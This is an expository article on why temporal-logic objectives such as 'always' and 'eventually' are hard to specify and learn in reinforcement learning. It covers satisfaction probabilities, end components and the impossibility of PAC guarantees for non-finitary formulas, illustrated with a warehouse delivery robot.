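# Why it is hard to state formally what a reinforcement learning agent must always or eventually do

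## Learning agents, random environments and temporal specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions in an environment and observing what follows. Engineers usually define the agent's task with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent learns to maximize the total. They can also define the task with a formal specification, a formula in temporal logic that states what must always hold and what must eventually happen. Each run of the agent in its environment either satisfies the formula or violates it.

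Temporal specifications are appealing because reward design mixes two decisions, what the agent should accomplish and which numbers will guide it there. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) separates them. Someone who trains a warehouse robot by reward has to decide when the rewards arrive and how much a collision counts against a successful move. The formula "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles" states the task without any of those numbers. It does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn the task, and much of the difficulty comes from "always" and "eventually", which apply to runs that have no end.

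### The environment and the policy

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial state, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.4. People in the way, a noisy sensor or faulty hardware could all keep the robot from moving, and the model does not distinguish between these causes.

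A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies are memoryless, meaning that they choose based on the current state alone. Others use the history so far, and temporal tasks often need them. Suppose a robot must go down a corridor to a place t and then return to its start. Halfway along the corridor, the right move depends on whether the robot has already been to t, which cannot be determined from its current cell. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that a memoryless policy is enough for simply reaching a target, but for temporal formulas in general the best policy needs finite memory, though no randomness.

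Once the policy is fixed, the only remaining variation is due to chance. The policy and MDP together generate runs, which are infinite sequences of states and actions s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ …, and determine the probability of each set of runs. Nobody ever observes a whole run, so a training log contains only a finite beginning of one, called a prefix. Much of what follows depends on how little a prefix can establish.

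In reinforcement learning, the agent knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe its access to the environment as two operations on a simulator, which may be the physical robot itself. "Reset" puts the system back in an initial state, and "step" takes an action and returns the next state. If an action leads to a certain state in about half of many attempts, the agent can estimate the probability at about 0.5, but it never gets the exact value.

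Formulas are built from basic statements, such as "at the charger", and a labelling function L maps each state of the environment to the set of basic statements that are true there. Whether a run satisfies a formula depends only on the resulting sequence of labels, so a labelling mistake can change which runs satisfy it. For example, if L omits the label "ledge" from a cell where the floor gives way, crossing that cell does not violate "never on the ledge".

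### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Four of them are enough here:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds one step from now.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
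- ψ U φ ("until"): φ holds now or at some later step, and ψ holds at every step before that one.

The operator U ("until") is stricter than the English word. Someone who waits at the stop until the bus comes may wait forever, but a run satisfies ψ U φ only if φ eventually holds. The other two long-range operators can be defined from U. F φ ("eventually φ") is equivalent to true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") is equivalent to ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does.

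*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives short formulas in this notation for three tasks often used to test learning algorithms. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, which must always stay up (G up). In mountain-car, a car must eventually reach its goal at the top of a hill (F goal). In pendulum swing-up, the pendulum must eventually reach the top and stay there forever (F G up). The order of the operators in the pendulum task matters. A run satisfies G F up if the pendulum keeps returning to the top, however often it falls in between, whereas F G up allows only a finite number of falls.

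Nesting also expresses sequence. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) write the taxi problem, in which a driver picks up a passenger and then drops them off, as F(p ∧ F q), where p is the pick-up and q is the drop-off. Another common pattern is response, G(a → F b), which means that whenever a happens, b happens at that step or later. The notation is still used, for instance in *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents generalise when a specification guides their learning.

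### Safety and liveness

The formulas G up and F goal differ in what a finite run can establish. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this difference exact. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. G up is a safety property because once the pole has fallen, the formula is false whatever happens next. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. F goal is a liveness property because even after a million failed steps, the agent might reach the goal on the next one. A finite run that reaches the goal therefore confirms F goal, but no finite run can refute it.

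This is true of the formula considered without an environment. Alpern and Schneider allow any sequence of states as a continuation, including sequences that a particular environment could never produce. If a robot lies at the bottom of a shaft with no way out, anyone who has the transition function can see that it will never reach its charger. But the agent does not have the transition function, and from its own observations it cannot easily tell a shaft with no exit from one whose exit opens very rarely.

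Many useful requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "reach g, and avoid b until then", written ¬b U g, combines a safety property (b does not happen before g) with a liveness property (g eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Adding a deadline turns "reach g" into a safety property. "Reach g within 100 steps", written F≤100 g, is one because any failure is certain by step 100 and cannot be undone later. Any success is also certain by then. Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if there is a fixed number of steps, the horizon, that is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

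| Formula | Reading | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G up | the pole always stays up | no | yes |
| F goal | the car eventually reaches the goal | yes | no |
| F G up | the pendulum eventually stays up for ever | no | no |
| G(a → F b) | every a leads to a b | no | no |
| ¬b U g | reach g without touching b first | yes | yes, but some runs never settle it |
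| F≤100 g | reach g within 100 steps | yes | yes, by step 100 |

### Satisfaction probability, thresholds and PAC guarantees

In a random environment the same policy can produce runs that satisfy a formula and runs that violate it. The natural score for a policy π is then its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run under π satisfies φ:

V(π) = P(a run of the MDP under π satisfies φ)

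The best policy is the one with the highest V. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example. From the starting state, action a₁ leads to the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. For "eventually reach the target", the policy that takes a₁ has a V of 0.5, while the policy that takes a₂ has a V of 1, because the probability of waiting for ever is 0. Plain "eventually" does not favour reaching the target sooner, so the second policy's V is 1 for every ε above 0, even ε = 0.001, where the average wait is a thousand steps.

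Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a threshold on the probability inside the formula itself. The grammar takes two lines in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023):

Φ ::= true | p | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P∼λ(ψ)

ψ ::= Φ U Φ

Here p is a basic statement, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and ∼ is one of the comparisons <, ≤, ≥ and >. A formula Φ is true or false of a state, and ψ is true or false of a run. For example, P≥0.99(¬ledge U charger) holds in a state if, from there, the probability that the robot reaches its charger without touching the ledge first is at least 0.99. In PCTL every temporal operator must be directly inside a P operator, so F G up is not allowed as written, because G is directly inside F. Practical tools are less strict. For example, the property language of PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models,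 also accepts a whole LTL formula inside P.

A single run can violate an LTL formula but not a threshold of this kind. If a robot falls off the ledge once, that run may be the one in a hundred that the threshold allows. Checking whether the robot meets the threshold requires either many runs or the transition function.

When the transition function is known, a program can do the check mechanically. Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish two tasks for a given MDP. Verification means checking that the threshold holds under every possible policy, and synthesis means finding one policy under which it holds. For verification, P≥0.8(F≤10 goal) means that the robot reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, however it chooses its moves. Computation time grows polynomially with the size of the MDP and, for full LTL, doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The doubly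 exponential growth matters less when formulas are short.

A learning agent cannot run this computation exactly, since it has only samples. The most it can hope for is a policy that is probably good and nearly the best available, and the PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct") makes that hope precise. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ, both above 0, and let the algorithm take N sampled transitions and return a policy π̂. Writing V* for the satisfaction probability of the best policy, the guarantee is

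P( V(π̂) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer P in the inequality accounts for the chance that an unlucky batch of samples misleads the algorithm during training, while the probability inside V accounts for the chance that even a good policy fails in use. If ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and the best possible policy succeeds with probability 0.60, the guarantee gives training at least a 99% chance of producing a policy that succeeds with probability 0.55 or more.

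The condition on N, the number of samples, makes the definition strict. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them and so could not tell when it had sampled enough. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the MDP, while Jothimurugan and colleagues allow any function of these quantities. Impossibility theorems show that neither version can be satisfied, even for F goal, without further assumptions about the environment.

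### A delivery robot

As an example, a robot works on a warehouse floor with a ledge along one side. Its state records which cell it occupies and whether it has a parcel to deliver. It can move in four directions, and at the loading bay it can scan a parcel, which makes it responsible for delivering that parcel. Two routes lead from the bay to the delivery desk. The short one runs along the ledge, and at each step on it the robot falls off with some probability p. The long one stays in the middle of the floor. The robot does not know p, and it cannot get back if it falls.

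The labelling function uses three basic statements: "ledge" is true when the robot has gone over the edge, "parcel" when it has scanned a parcel and not yet handed it over, and "delivered" at the step when it hands one over. The robot must always stay off the ledge and eventually deliver each parcel:

G ¬ledge ∧ G(parcel → F delivered)

The ledge requirement is a safety property and the parcel requirement is a liveness property. Even this small formula relies on the robot handling one parcel at a time. If it could handle several at once, a robot that lost one behind a shelf but kept delivering new ones forever would still satisfy the formula, because "F delivered" requires only that some parcel be delivered later. Giving each parcel its own pair of labels fixes this.

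Four difficulties make it hard to trust a robot to satisfy this formula. First, if every route carries some risk of a slip, even the best policy may satisfy the formula with a probability below 1, and that probability may be 0 if the robot runs forever. Second, the probabilities are unknown, and no finite number of trials can rule out a small chance of slipping on a step that has never slipped. Third, a real floor is not a grid, and if a gust or a shove can be of any size, there may be no region in which the robot is certain to stay. Fourth, the robot's actions determine which states it meets, so it can satisfy the parcel requirement by never scanning a parcel.

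## What chance events do to "always" and "eventually"

Even if an engineer has measured every slip and jam in the warehouse and knows the transition function exactly, it is hard to state what the robot must do. Over infinitely many steps, a small probability tends to become 0 or 1.

### Small risks over many steps

Let each step along the ledge carry a slip probability of 0.001, whatever happened before. The robot gets through n such steps with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for n = 1,000 and approaches 0 as n grows. One slip is enough to violate G ¬ledge ("always off the ledge"), so the satisfaction probability V is 0 for every policy that keeps going back to the ledge for ever. A ledge that is a hundred times safer only postpones the fall:

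| Slip probability per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.00005 | 0 |

V is 0 for both ledges, even though anyone would rather send a robot along the safer one. Littman and colleagues reduce the problem to a choice between two actions, each with a fixed probability per step of keeping the agent in a good state. If both probabilities are below 1, the actions are equally good for "always in a good state", even if one probability is 0.5 and the other is 0.999999. If the best achievable V is 0, every policy is optimal, including one that drives the robot over the edge on its first move.

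A risk that eventually ends lowers V less. A robot that takes ten ledge steps to reach the desk and then stops has a V of about 0.99. If it uses the ledge for a hundred steps and then switches permanently to a risk-free route, its V is 0.905. The formula ranks these policies sensibly and fails only when the risk recurs forever.

Compounding helps the agent under "eventually" because it makes a rare success certain, whereas under "always" it turns a rare accident into certain failure. If the scanner at the loading bay works on each attempt with probability 0.001, "eventually scan the parcel" has a V of 1, for the same reason that waiting for a rare move to the target did earlier.

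### Two readings of "served with probability 0.98"

Compounding also makes ordinary sentences ambiguous. Take the requirement "requests are served with probability 0.98", for a server that has ten steps to serve each request. Assume that requests arrive more than ten steps apart, so that one service never counts for two requests. The sentence could mean that each request, taken separately, has a 0.98 chance:

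P≥1( G (request → P≥0.98( F≤10 served )) )

Or it could mean that there is a 0.98 chance of the server never missing a request at all:

P≥0.98( G (request → F≤10 served) )

The per-request formula is in PCTL because each temporal operator has its own P. A lecture on the model checker PRISM gives a formula similar to its inner part, send → P≥0.95 [ true U≤10 deliver ], meaning that if a message is sent, it arrives within ten steps with probability at least 0.95. That formula alone describes a single state, and the outer P≥1(G …) extends it to every state the system can reach. The all-requests formula has F inside G with no P between them, so it is an LTL formula under a single probability threshold.

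If the server serves each request independently with probability 0.98, it always meets the per-request requirement. But the probability that it serves all of the first 100 requests is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and the probability that it serves all of infinitely many is 0. To have a 0.98 chance of serving all 100, it could miss only about one request in 5,000 on average.

The all-requests formula is stricter than the per-request formula only when failures are independent. For example, a server that is dead from the start in 2% of runs and works perfectly in the rest satisfies the all-requests formula, because 98% of its runs contain no missed request. It violates the per-request formula, because it can reach a state (dead, with a request waiting) in which the chance of service is 0. So neither formula implies the other. Someone who sends a single request to a running server needs the per-request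 guarantee, while someone whose job requires a hundred requests to all succeed needs the all-requests guarantee.

### Surely, almost surely, and with probability at least q

A policy satisfies a formula surely if every run it can produce satisfies the formula, and almost surely if the satisfying runs have total probability 1. The scanner could jam on every attempt forever, since no single attempt has to succeed, but the probability of such a run is 0. The robot therefore scans its parcel almost surely but not surely.

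For safety properties, sure and almost-sure satisfaction are equivalent, at least when the MDP is finite. Any run that violates a safety property does so within some finite prefix, and any prefix that can occur has positive probability, because its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. So if a fall is possible, V is below 1. The two can differ only when a property has a liveness part, where a violation may require infinitely many unlucky outcomes in a row.

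Computer scientists who verify randomised programs usually settle for almost-sure satisfaction. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis call such a program correct if it satisfies its formula with probability 1. If a scheduler makes some of the program's choices, the probability must be 1 whatever it chooses. Requiring sure satisfaction would rule out any protocol that tosses a coin until it lands heads, because the coin could land tails forever. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) recalls that in a finite MDP, if policies can bring the probability of satisfying the formula arbitrarily close to 1, some policy satisfies it with probability exactly 1.

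A requirement to succeed "with probability at least q", for q below 1, is weaker still, because it allows a positive fraction of runs to fail. One specification can mix all of these requirements. *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies policies that must satisfy one property surely, another almost surely and a third with non-zero probability. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses separate winning regions, the sets of states from which some policy succeeds, for sure and almost-sure satisfaction.

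The parts of a mixed specification can interact in ways that are easy to miss. Jansen (2024), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty (Meets Neurosymbolic AI)*, gives this one for a delivery drone, where H is the halting pad:

P=1( G (delivery → F H) ) ∧ P≤0.001( F crash )

It looks like a strict rule about returning plus a small allowance for crashes. But suppose that a crashed drone never flies again. Any chance of a crash between a delivery and the pad, however small, then breaks the P=1 part, so the drone can use its crash allowance only when it does not owe a return. The allowance also has no time limit, so a drone that flies for ever with a fixed crash risk per flight will exceed it. (Jansen's English version puts the limit at 0.001%, which is a hundred times stricter than the 0.001 in the formula.)

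### End components and the best satisfaction probability

An omega-regular property is any property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, and every LTL formula defines one. To compute the best V for such a property, a program first runs the automaton alongside the environment. The automaton reads the labels and tracks progress, such as whether a delivery is still due. Each pair of an environment state and an automaton state becomes one state of a larger MDP. The program can then number these states so that a run satisfies the property exactly when the smallest number it visits infinitely often is even.

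What can recur for ever in an MDP depends on its end components. An end component is a set of states, with one or more permitted actions for each, that meets two conditions:

- no permitted action has any chance of leading outside the set;
- the agent can get from each state in the set to every other by permitted actions.

In the warehouse, a loop between bay and desk through the middle of the floor is an end component if the robot cannot fall anywhere on it. The bottom of the ledge is also an end component. A loop that includes the ledge is not, because each step on the ledge may drop the robot to the bottom, and it cannot get back.

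*Revelations* (2024) states the main theorem about end components, which it credits to de Alfaro (1997). From inside any end component, an agent can follow a policy that almost surely visits exactly that component's states and actions infinitely often. Under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often almost surely form an end component. The second part is another case of chances compounding over repeated tries. If the agent keeps taking an action that has a fixed chance of leading out of a set, it will almost surely leave infinitely often, so states outside the set recur as well.

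Within one end component, an agent that stays there can satisfy the property with probability 1 or with probability 0, and nothing in between. This leads to a computation in two steps, which Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, trace to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis:

1. Find the set X of states from which some policy satisfies the property almost surely.
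2. Find the policy that maximises the probability of reaching X.

The maximum in step 2 is the best satisfaction probability V*. No policy can do better, because almost every run ends up in some end component, and a run that never enters X ends up in a losing end component. A policy can achieve this maximum by switching to an almost-surely winning policy when the run enters X.

Step 1 uses only the graph of possible transitions, so it makes no difference whether a transition has probability 0.9 or 0.000001. For a property of the form G F b ("b again and again"), *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) uses the fact that some policy wins almost surely if it can still reach b from every state it might enter. So a program can delete the states that cannot reach b, then delete every action that might lead to a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes.

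Step 2 uses the probabilities. In lectures at Oxford, Parker works through an example on the six-cell grid described earlier, where the robot should reach a goal. Graph analysis settles four cells. Some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from two of them, and no policy can reach it from the other two. The remaining cells are the start and the cell to its east, which has a best value of 0.5. If x is the probability of reaching the goal from the start by repeating "east", which works with probability 0.6 on each try, then x = 0.4x + 0.6 × 0.5, so x = 0.5. Choosing "south" gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.45, so the best policy goes east and V* is 0.5.

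Courcoubetis and Yannakakis also combined graph analysis with linear equations to check a Markov chain, which is what remains of an MDP once the policy leaves no choices open. They start with an innermost φ U ψ in the formula and use only the graph to sort the states into those where it holds with probability 1, with probability 0, or with a probability in between. They then solve a system of linear equations to get the exact values for the in-between states. The algorithm replaces φ U ψ with a new basic statement, splits each in-between state into a copy where the statement is true and a copy where it is false, and moves on to the next operator. Checking whether V is 1 takes time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula, compared with doubly exponential for an MDP. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis later constructed optimal policies for goals that combine several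 omega-regular properties in *Markov decision processes and regular events* (1998).

### The jump at probability 0

Step 1 depends on which transitions are possible, so raising a transition's probability from 0 to any positive value can completely change the result. Suppose the delivery robot must stay off the ledge and keep delivering forever, G ¬ledge ∧ G F delivered. It has to take ten ledge steps once, and can then work in the middle of the floor without risk. The middle of the floor is in X, and V* is 0.999¹⁰, about 0.99. Now add a slip probability of 10⁻¹² at a spot that every delivery loop crosses. At one crossing per second, the average wait for that slip is over 30,000 years. But no delivery loop is an end component any more, so X is empty and V* falls to 0.

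*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) gives a minimal example, a Markov chain with two states. If the first state leads back to itself with probability 1, the objective "stay in the first state for ever" has value 1. If it leads back with probability 1 − ε and otherwise to the second state, the value is 0 for every ε above 0. The values therefore differ by 1 even when the transition probabilities are almost identical.

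He also proves that this is the only way for a jump to occur. If two models allow exactly the same transitions, have |S| states each and differ by at most ε in any transition probability, then their best values differ by at most

(1 + ε/η)^(2|S|) − 1

where η is the smallest non-zero transition probability in one of them. This goes to 0 with ε, so there is no jump, but the bound can be weak. With 50 states, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.00001, it comes to about 0.105. If η is 0.001 instead, it comes to 1.7, which tells an engineer nothing, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

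How much this helps depends on whether engineers know which transitions are possible. Chatterjee thinks they often do, because a designer typically knows which variables can change in a given state and lacks only the exact probabilities. That seems right for a communication protocol but less convincing for a warehouse floor, where engineers may not know whether a robot can slip in the middle. An agent that learns from samples cannot tell a probability of 0 from a very small one.

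A modeller cannot safely give every transition a tiny positive probability. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that this changes a reachability problem, since every state can then follow every other. In such a model, "eventually reach the goal" has value 1 and "always avoid the ledge" has value 0 under every policy. Gaussian noise causes similar trouble in continuous state spaces because it can push a system any distance.

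### Repairs and the judgements they require

Specifiers have several ways to get a useful ranking back, and each one makes them choose something that the plain formula left out.

A threshold requires the probability of meeting the specification to be at least q, rather than as high as possible. A threshold alone doesn't help with the recurring ledge risk, because V is 0 and P≥q(G ¬ledge) is therefore false for any q above 0. It is useful when V is strictly between 0 and 1, as it is for a single crossing. The person writing the specification has to choose q and accept that, if q = 0.95, policies with probabilities of 0.951 and 0.999 both pass equally.

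With a finite horizon, risk stops compounding after the last step. Over 1,000 steps, the two ledges in the table score 0.37 and 0.99, so the safer one ranks higher, as anyone would expect. But the length of the horizon can decide which policy wins. Suppose one route carries a single risk of 0.05 and is safe from then on, while another carries a risk of 0.0001 at every step. Over 100 steps the second route is better, 0.99 against 0.95, but past about 513 steps the first is better. The best action can also depend on the time left. On Parker's grid, a robot with one step left should go south, which reaches the goal with probability 0.4, because east cannot reach it in time. With two steps left, east is better, 0.46 against 0.45. The optimal policy therefore has to keep track of the steps left, and the objective gives no weight to what happens after the last one.

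Littman and colleagues replace the fixed cut-off with operators that expire at random. If "always off the ledge" expires with probability 0.001 after each safe step, the two ledges score about 0.50 and 0.99. Whoever writes the specification then chooses an average duration instead of a fixed one.

Another option is to limit how often failures happen. *Controller synthesis for MDPs and Frequency LTL\GU* (Forejt, Krčál and Křetínský, 2015) studies an extension of LTL that can express how often events occur along a run, and recommends it for probabilistic systems that cannot meet strict guarantees. *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties* (Baier, Bertrand and colleagues, 2019) defines long-run probabilities for path properties and looks for policies that optimise them. A long-run rate can distinguish a robot that slips once in 1,000 steps from one that slips once in 100,000, if somebody lifts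 it back onto the floor each time. If a fall is permanent, each robot spends all but finitely many steps at the bottom, so their long-run rates are equally bad, although the average number of steps before the fall still differs. Long-run rates also ignore any finite stretch of time, so a thousand falls in the first week have no effect on the rate if none follow. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether failures are recoverable and whether their timing matters.

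Specifiers can also rank their objectives, for example safety first and deliveries second. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013) does something similar with numerical payoffs, requiring a policy to guarantee a minimum in the worst case and also do well on average. When risk recurs, a strict ranking can lead to dangerous behavior. If every policy that moves has some chance of falling at each step and the robot cannot stand still, all policies tie at 0 on "always off the ledge". Deliveries then break the tie, and the robot takes the short route along the edge. If the robot can stand still without risk, standing still has a V of 1 and beats every policy that keeps delivering, however small the danger. Under a strict ranking, no number of deliveries can make up for any loss of safety, so the specifier has to decide whether they want that.

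## Learning from samples: impossibility theorems and the assumptions that lift them

An engineer who has the transition function can compute the best satisfaction probability V*, even when it is 0. A learning agent has only samples, and for most formulas no sample size chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues proved that an agent can learn an LTL formula with a PAC guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. An agent can therefore learn "reach the charger within 100 steps" with such a guarantee, but not "eventually reach the charger" or "always stay off the ledge".

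### Two environments that look the same

The core of the proof needs only three states and two actions. A robot stands in front of a door with two buttons, a₁ and a₂. In environment M₁, each press of a₁ opens the door with probability p, and each press of a₂ jams it permanently with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In environment M₂, the two buttons' effects are swapped. The task is F open ("eventually the door opens").

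In either environment, the best policy keeps pressing the right button and has a V of 1. Any policy's V in M₁ and V in M₂ add up to 1, because each press settles the outcome with probability p, whichever button the robot chooses, and the press that settles it opens the door in exactly one of the two environments. So a policy with a V of at least 0.95 in M₁ has a V of at most 0.05 in M₂.

Now suppose that the agent draws N samples and the door never moves. Such a log is equally likely in both environments, so the agent has no basis for returning a different policy in one than in the other, and no policy is near-optimal in both. Given such a log, the agent therefore fails with probability at least ½ in at least one of the environments. The log itself has probability at least (1 − p)^N. A PAC guarantee allows a total failure probability of at most δ, so

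½ (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

for any δ below ½ and any tolerance ε below ½. For small p the bound is close to (1/p) × ln(1/(2δ)):

| p | Fewest samples for δ = 0.1 | Fewest samples for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 3,911 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | about 3.9 million |

The bound rules out a guarantee because it depends on p and N may not. Its size alone would not rule one out. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever p is, so any rule that computes N from the size of the MDP, ε and δ gives the same N for every p, and that N is too small when p is small enough. The argument rules out exponential rules as well as polynomial ones. It also applies to agents with better access than "reset" and "step" provide, because the proof lets the agent sample any action in any state at any time.

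The result is less strange given how long the task takes. With p = 0.000001, even the best policy presses the button a million times on average before the door opens, so the agent needs only about 1.6 times as many samples as one successful run takes. The formula F open does not penalize waiting, so an environment in which nothing happens for a million steps is treated the same as any other.

A deadline removes the difficulty because the choice of policy then barely affects the chance of success in such environments. With a limit of 100 presses and p = 0.0001, the best policy opens the door with probability about 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.05, every policy is therefore near-optimal, even one that presses only the jamming button, so the guarantee holds in this environment but doesn't rule out any policy.

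### From one formula to all the others

The same pair of environments also establishes the impossibility result for G ¬jammed ("the door never jams"). To extend the result to every other formula without a deadline, Yang and colleagues use what they call uncommittable words, where a word is an infinite sequence of labels.

Consider a word that starts with a finite block and then repeats another block forever. If the formula accepts this word, the word is uncommittable when there is an ending that makes the formula reject, however many repetitions come before it. For G up, "up, up, up, …" is such a word, because a fall after any number of steps violates the formula. A rejected word is likewise uncommittable when there is an ending that makes the formula accept after any number of repetitions. For F goal, "no goal, no goal, …" is an example, because reaching the goal at any later step satisfies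 the formula. F G up has both kinds, since a pendulum that has stayed up for any length of time can still go down for good, and one that has stayed down can still come up for good.

Any uncommittable word can be used to rebuild the door problem. The agent goes round a loop whose labels spell the word's repeated block, and at the end of each lap it chooses between two actions. Each action has probability p of moving the agent permanently out of the loop, one into a good region, where the formula comes out true, and the other into a bad region, where it comes out false. The two environments differ only in which action leads to which region. Apart from runs that stay in the loop forever, which have probability 0, a run satisfies the formula exactly when it enters the good region. The agent therefore faces the same problem as with F open, and the same bound on N applies.

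It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. If success cannot always be confirmed after finitely many steps, the automaton for the formula must have a reachable accepting loop from which a run can still move to a rejecting loop. Otherwise, entering an accepting loop would guarantee success, and success could always be confirmed in finite time. The labels along these loops give an uncommittable accepted word. The same argument, with accepting and rejecting swapped, shows that a formula whose failure cannot always be confirmed in finite time has an uncommittable rejected word. These two cases cover every non-finitary formula, because a formula whose success and failure can both always be confirmed in finite time is finitary.

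For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of the theorem by construction. They compile the formula into a finite automaton that determines within H steps whether the formula is satisfied, run the automaton alongside the environment, and give a reward of 1 if the formula is satisfied. A known algorithm for fixed-length tasks then learns a near-optimal policy. Its sample bound has terms in H³/ε² and H⁴/ε, so doubling H multiplies the bound by at least 8. The automaton can also be doubly exponentially larger than the formula.

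Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) showed at the same time, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the class of safety specifications or for the class of reachability specifications. They define this guarantee differently. The algorithm must output a policy after every step, indefinitely, and with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of these policies are worse than the best policy by more than ε. N can be any function of the sizes of the MDP and the formula, 1/ε and 1/δ.

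Yang and colleagues point out that a theorem about a whole class of formulas leaves open whether particular formulas in the class are learnable. Their own result applies to individual formulas and rules out that possibility. The impossibility result of Alur and colleagues, on the other hand, holds even though the algorithm never has to identify which of its policies is good.

Reinforcement learning for long-run average reward also lacks such guarantees without assumptions about the environment, so temporal logic is not the source of the problem. Discounted rewards, which give the distant future little weight, do allow these guarantees.

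### Fifteen algorithms on the door problem

Yang and colleagues also tested whether published algorithms depend on p in practice. They combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning rules and ran all fifteen combinations on the door problem. They tried five values of p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and 21 values of N, from 10 to 100,000. For each pair of values, they repeated the training until they had a good estimate of the probability that the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

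At every p, this probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N grew, and the smaller p was, the larger N had to be before the curve rose. The results were similar on a grid where each move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 and some cells trapped the agent permanently. An agent in an unknown environment has no access to p, which the experimenters chose, so it cannot determine which curve it is on or whether 10,000 samples are enough to be past the rise.

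According to Yang and colleagues, the number of samples needed for a probability of 0.9 "grows exponentially" as p decreases. Their lower bound grows only like 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. Most likely, "exponentially" refers to the spacing of the experiment. Each step divides p by about 3.2, so anything proportional to 1/p grows by the same factor at each step, which is exponential in the number of steps. Growth exponential in 1/p would be much more serious, but it is hard to reconcile with all fifteen algorithms converging within 100,000 samples. If some of them do need more than a constant multiple of 1/p samples, a better algorithm might reduce the number to such a multiple, but no algorithm can need fewer samples than the lower bound.

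### What an agent would have to know

The impossibility proof works only if p can be arbitrarily small, so it fails when the agent knows something that bounds p away from 0. The most direct such assumption is a lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. Yang and colleagues credit Brázdil and colleagues (2014) with a PAC guarantee under this assumption, and Palasamudram and colleagues credit Ashok and colleagues (2019) with another.

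The assumption lets an agent treat an outcome as impossible after trying the action enough times without seeing it. If every possible outcome of an action has probability at least p_min, then n tries miss a given outcome with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. With p_min = 0.001, an agent that accepts an error probability of 0.001 can rule out an unseen outcome after 6,905 tries. In the earlier delivery robot example, adding a slip probability of 10⁻¹² reduced V* from 0.99 to 0. An agent that assumes a p_min of 0.001 on that floor would almost certainly see 6,905 safe crossings and wrongly conclude that a slip is impossible. The designer of a randomised protocol can often work out p_min from the protocol's coin tosses, but I know of no comparable source for a warehouse floor.

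Ashok and colleagues' algorithm can also run for a fixed time and then report the tolerance ε it has reached. Yang and colleagues note that this ε may be 1, in which case the user learns nothing.

Other results assume a limit on time instead of probability. The method of Fu and Topcu (2014) requires knowing how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state. Perez and colleagues (2023) use a mixing time T, roughly how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, and their sample bound grows with T³. Svoboda and colleagues (2024) use an expected conditional distance, in effect the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it. In the door problem all of these times are about 1/p, so an upper limit on any of them also sets a lower limit on p.

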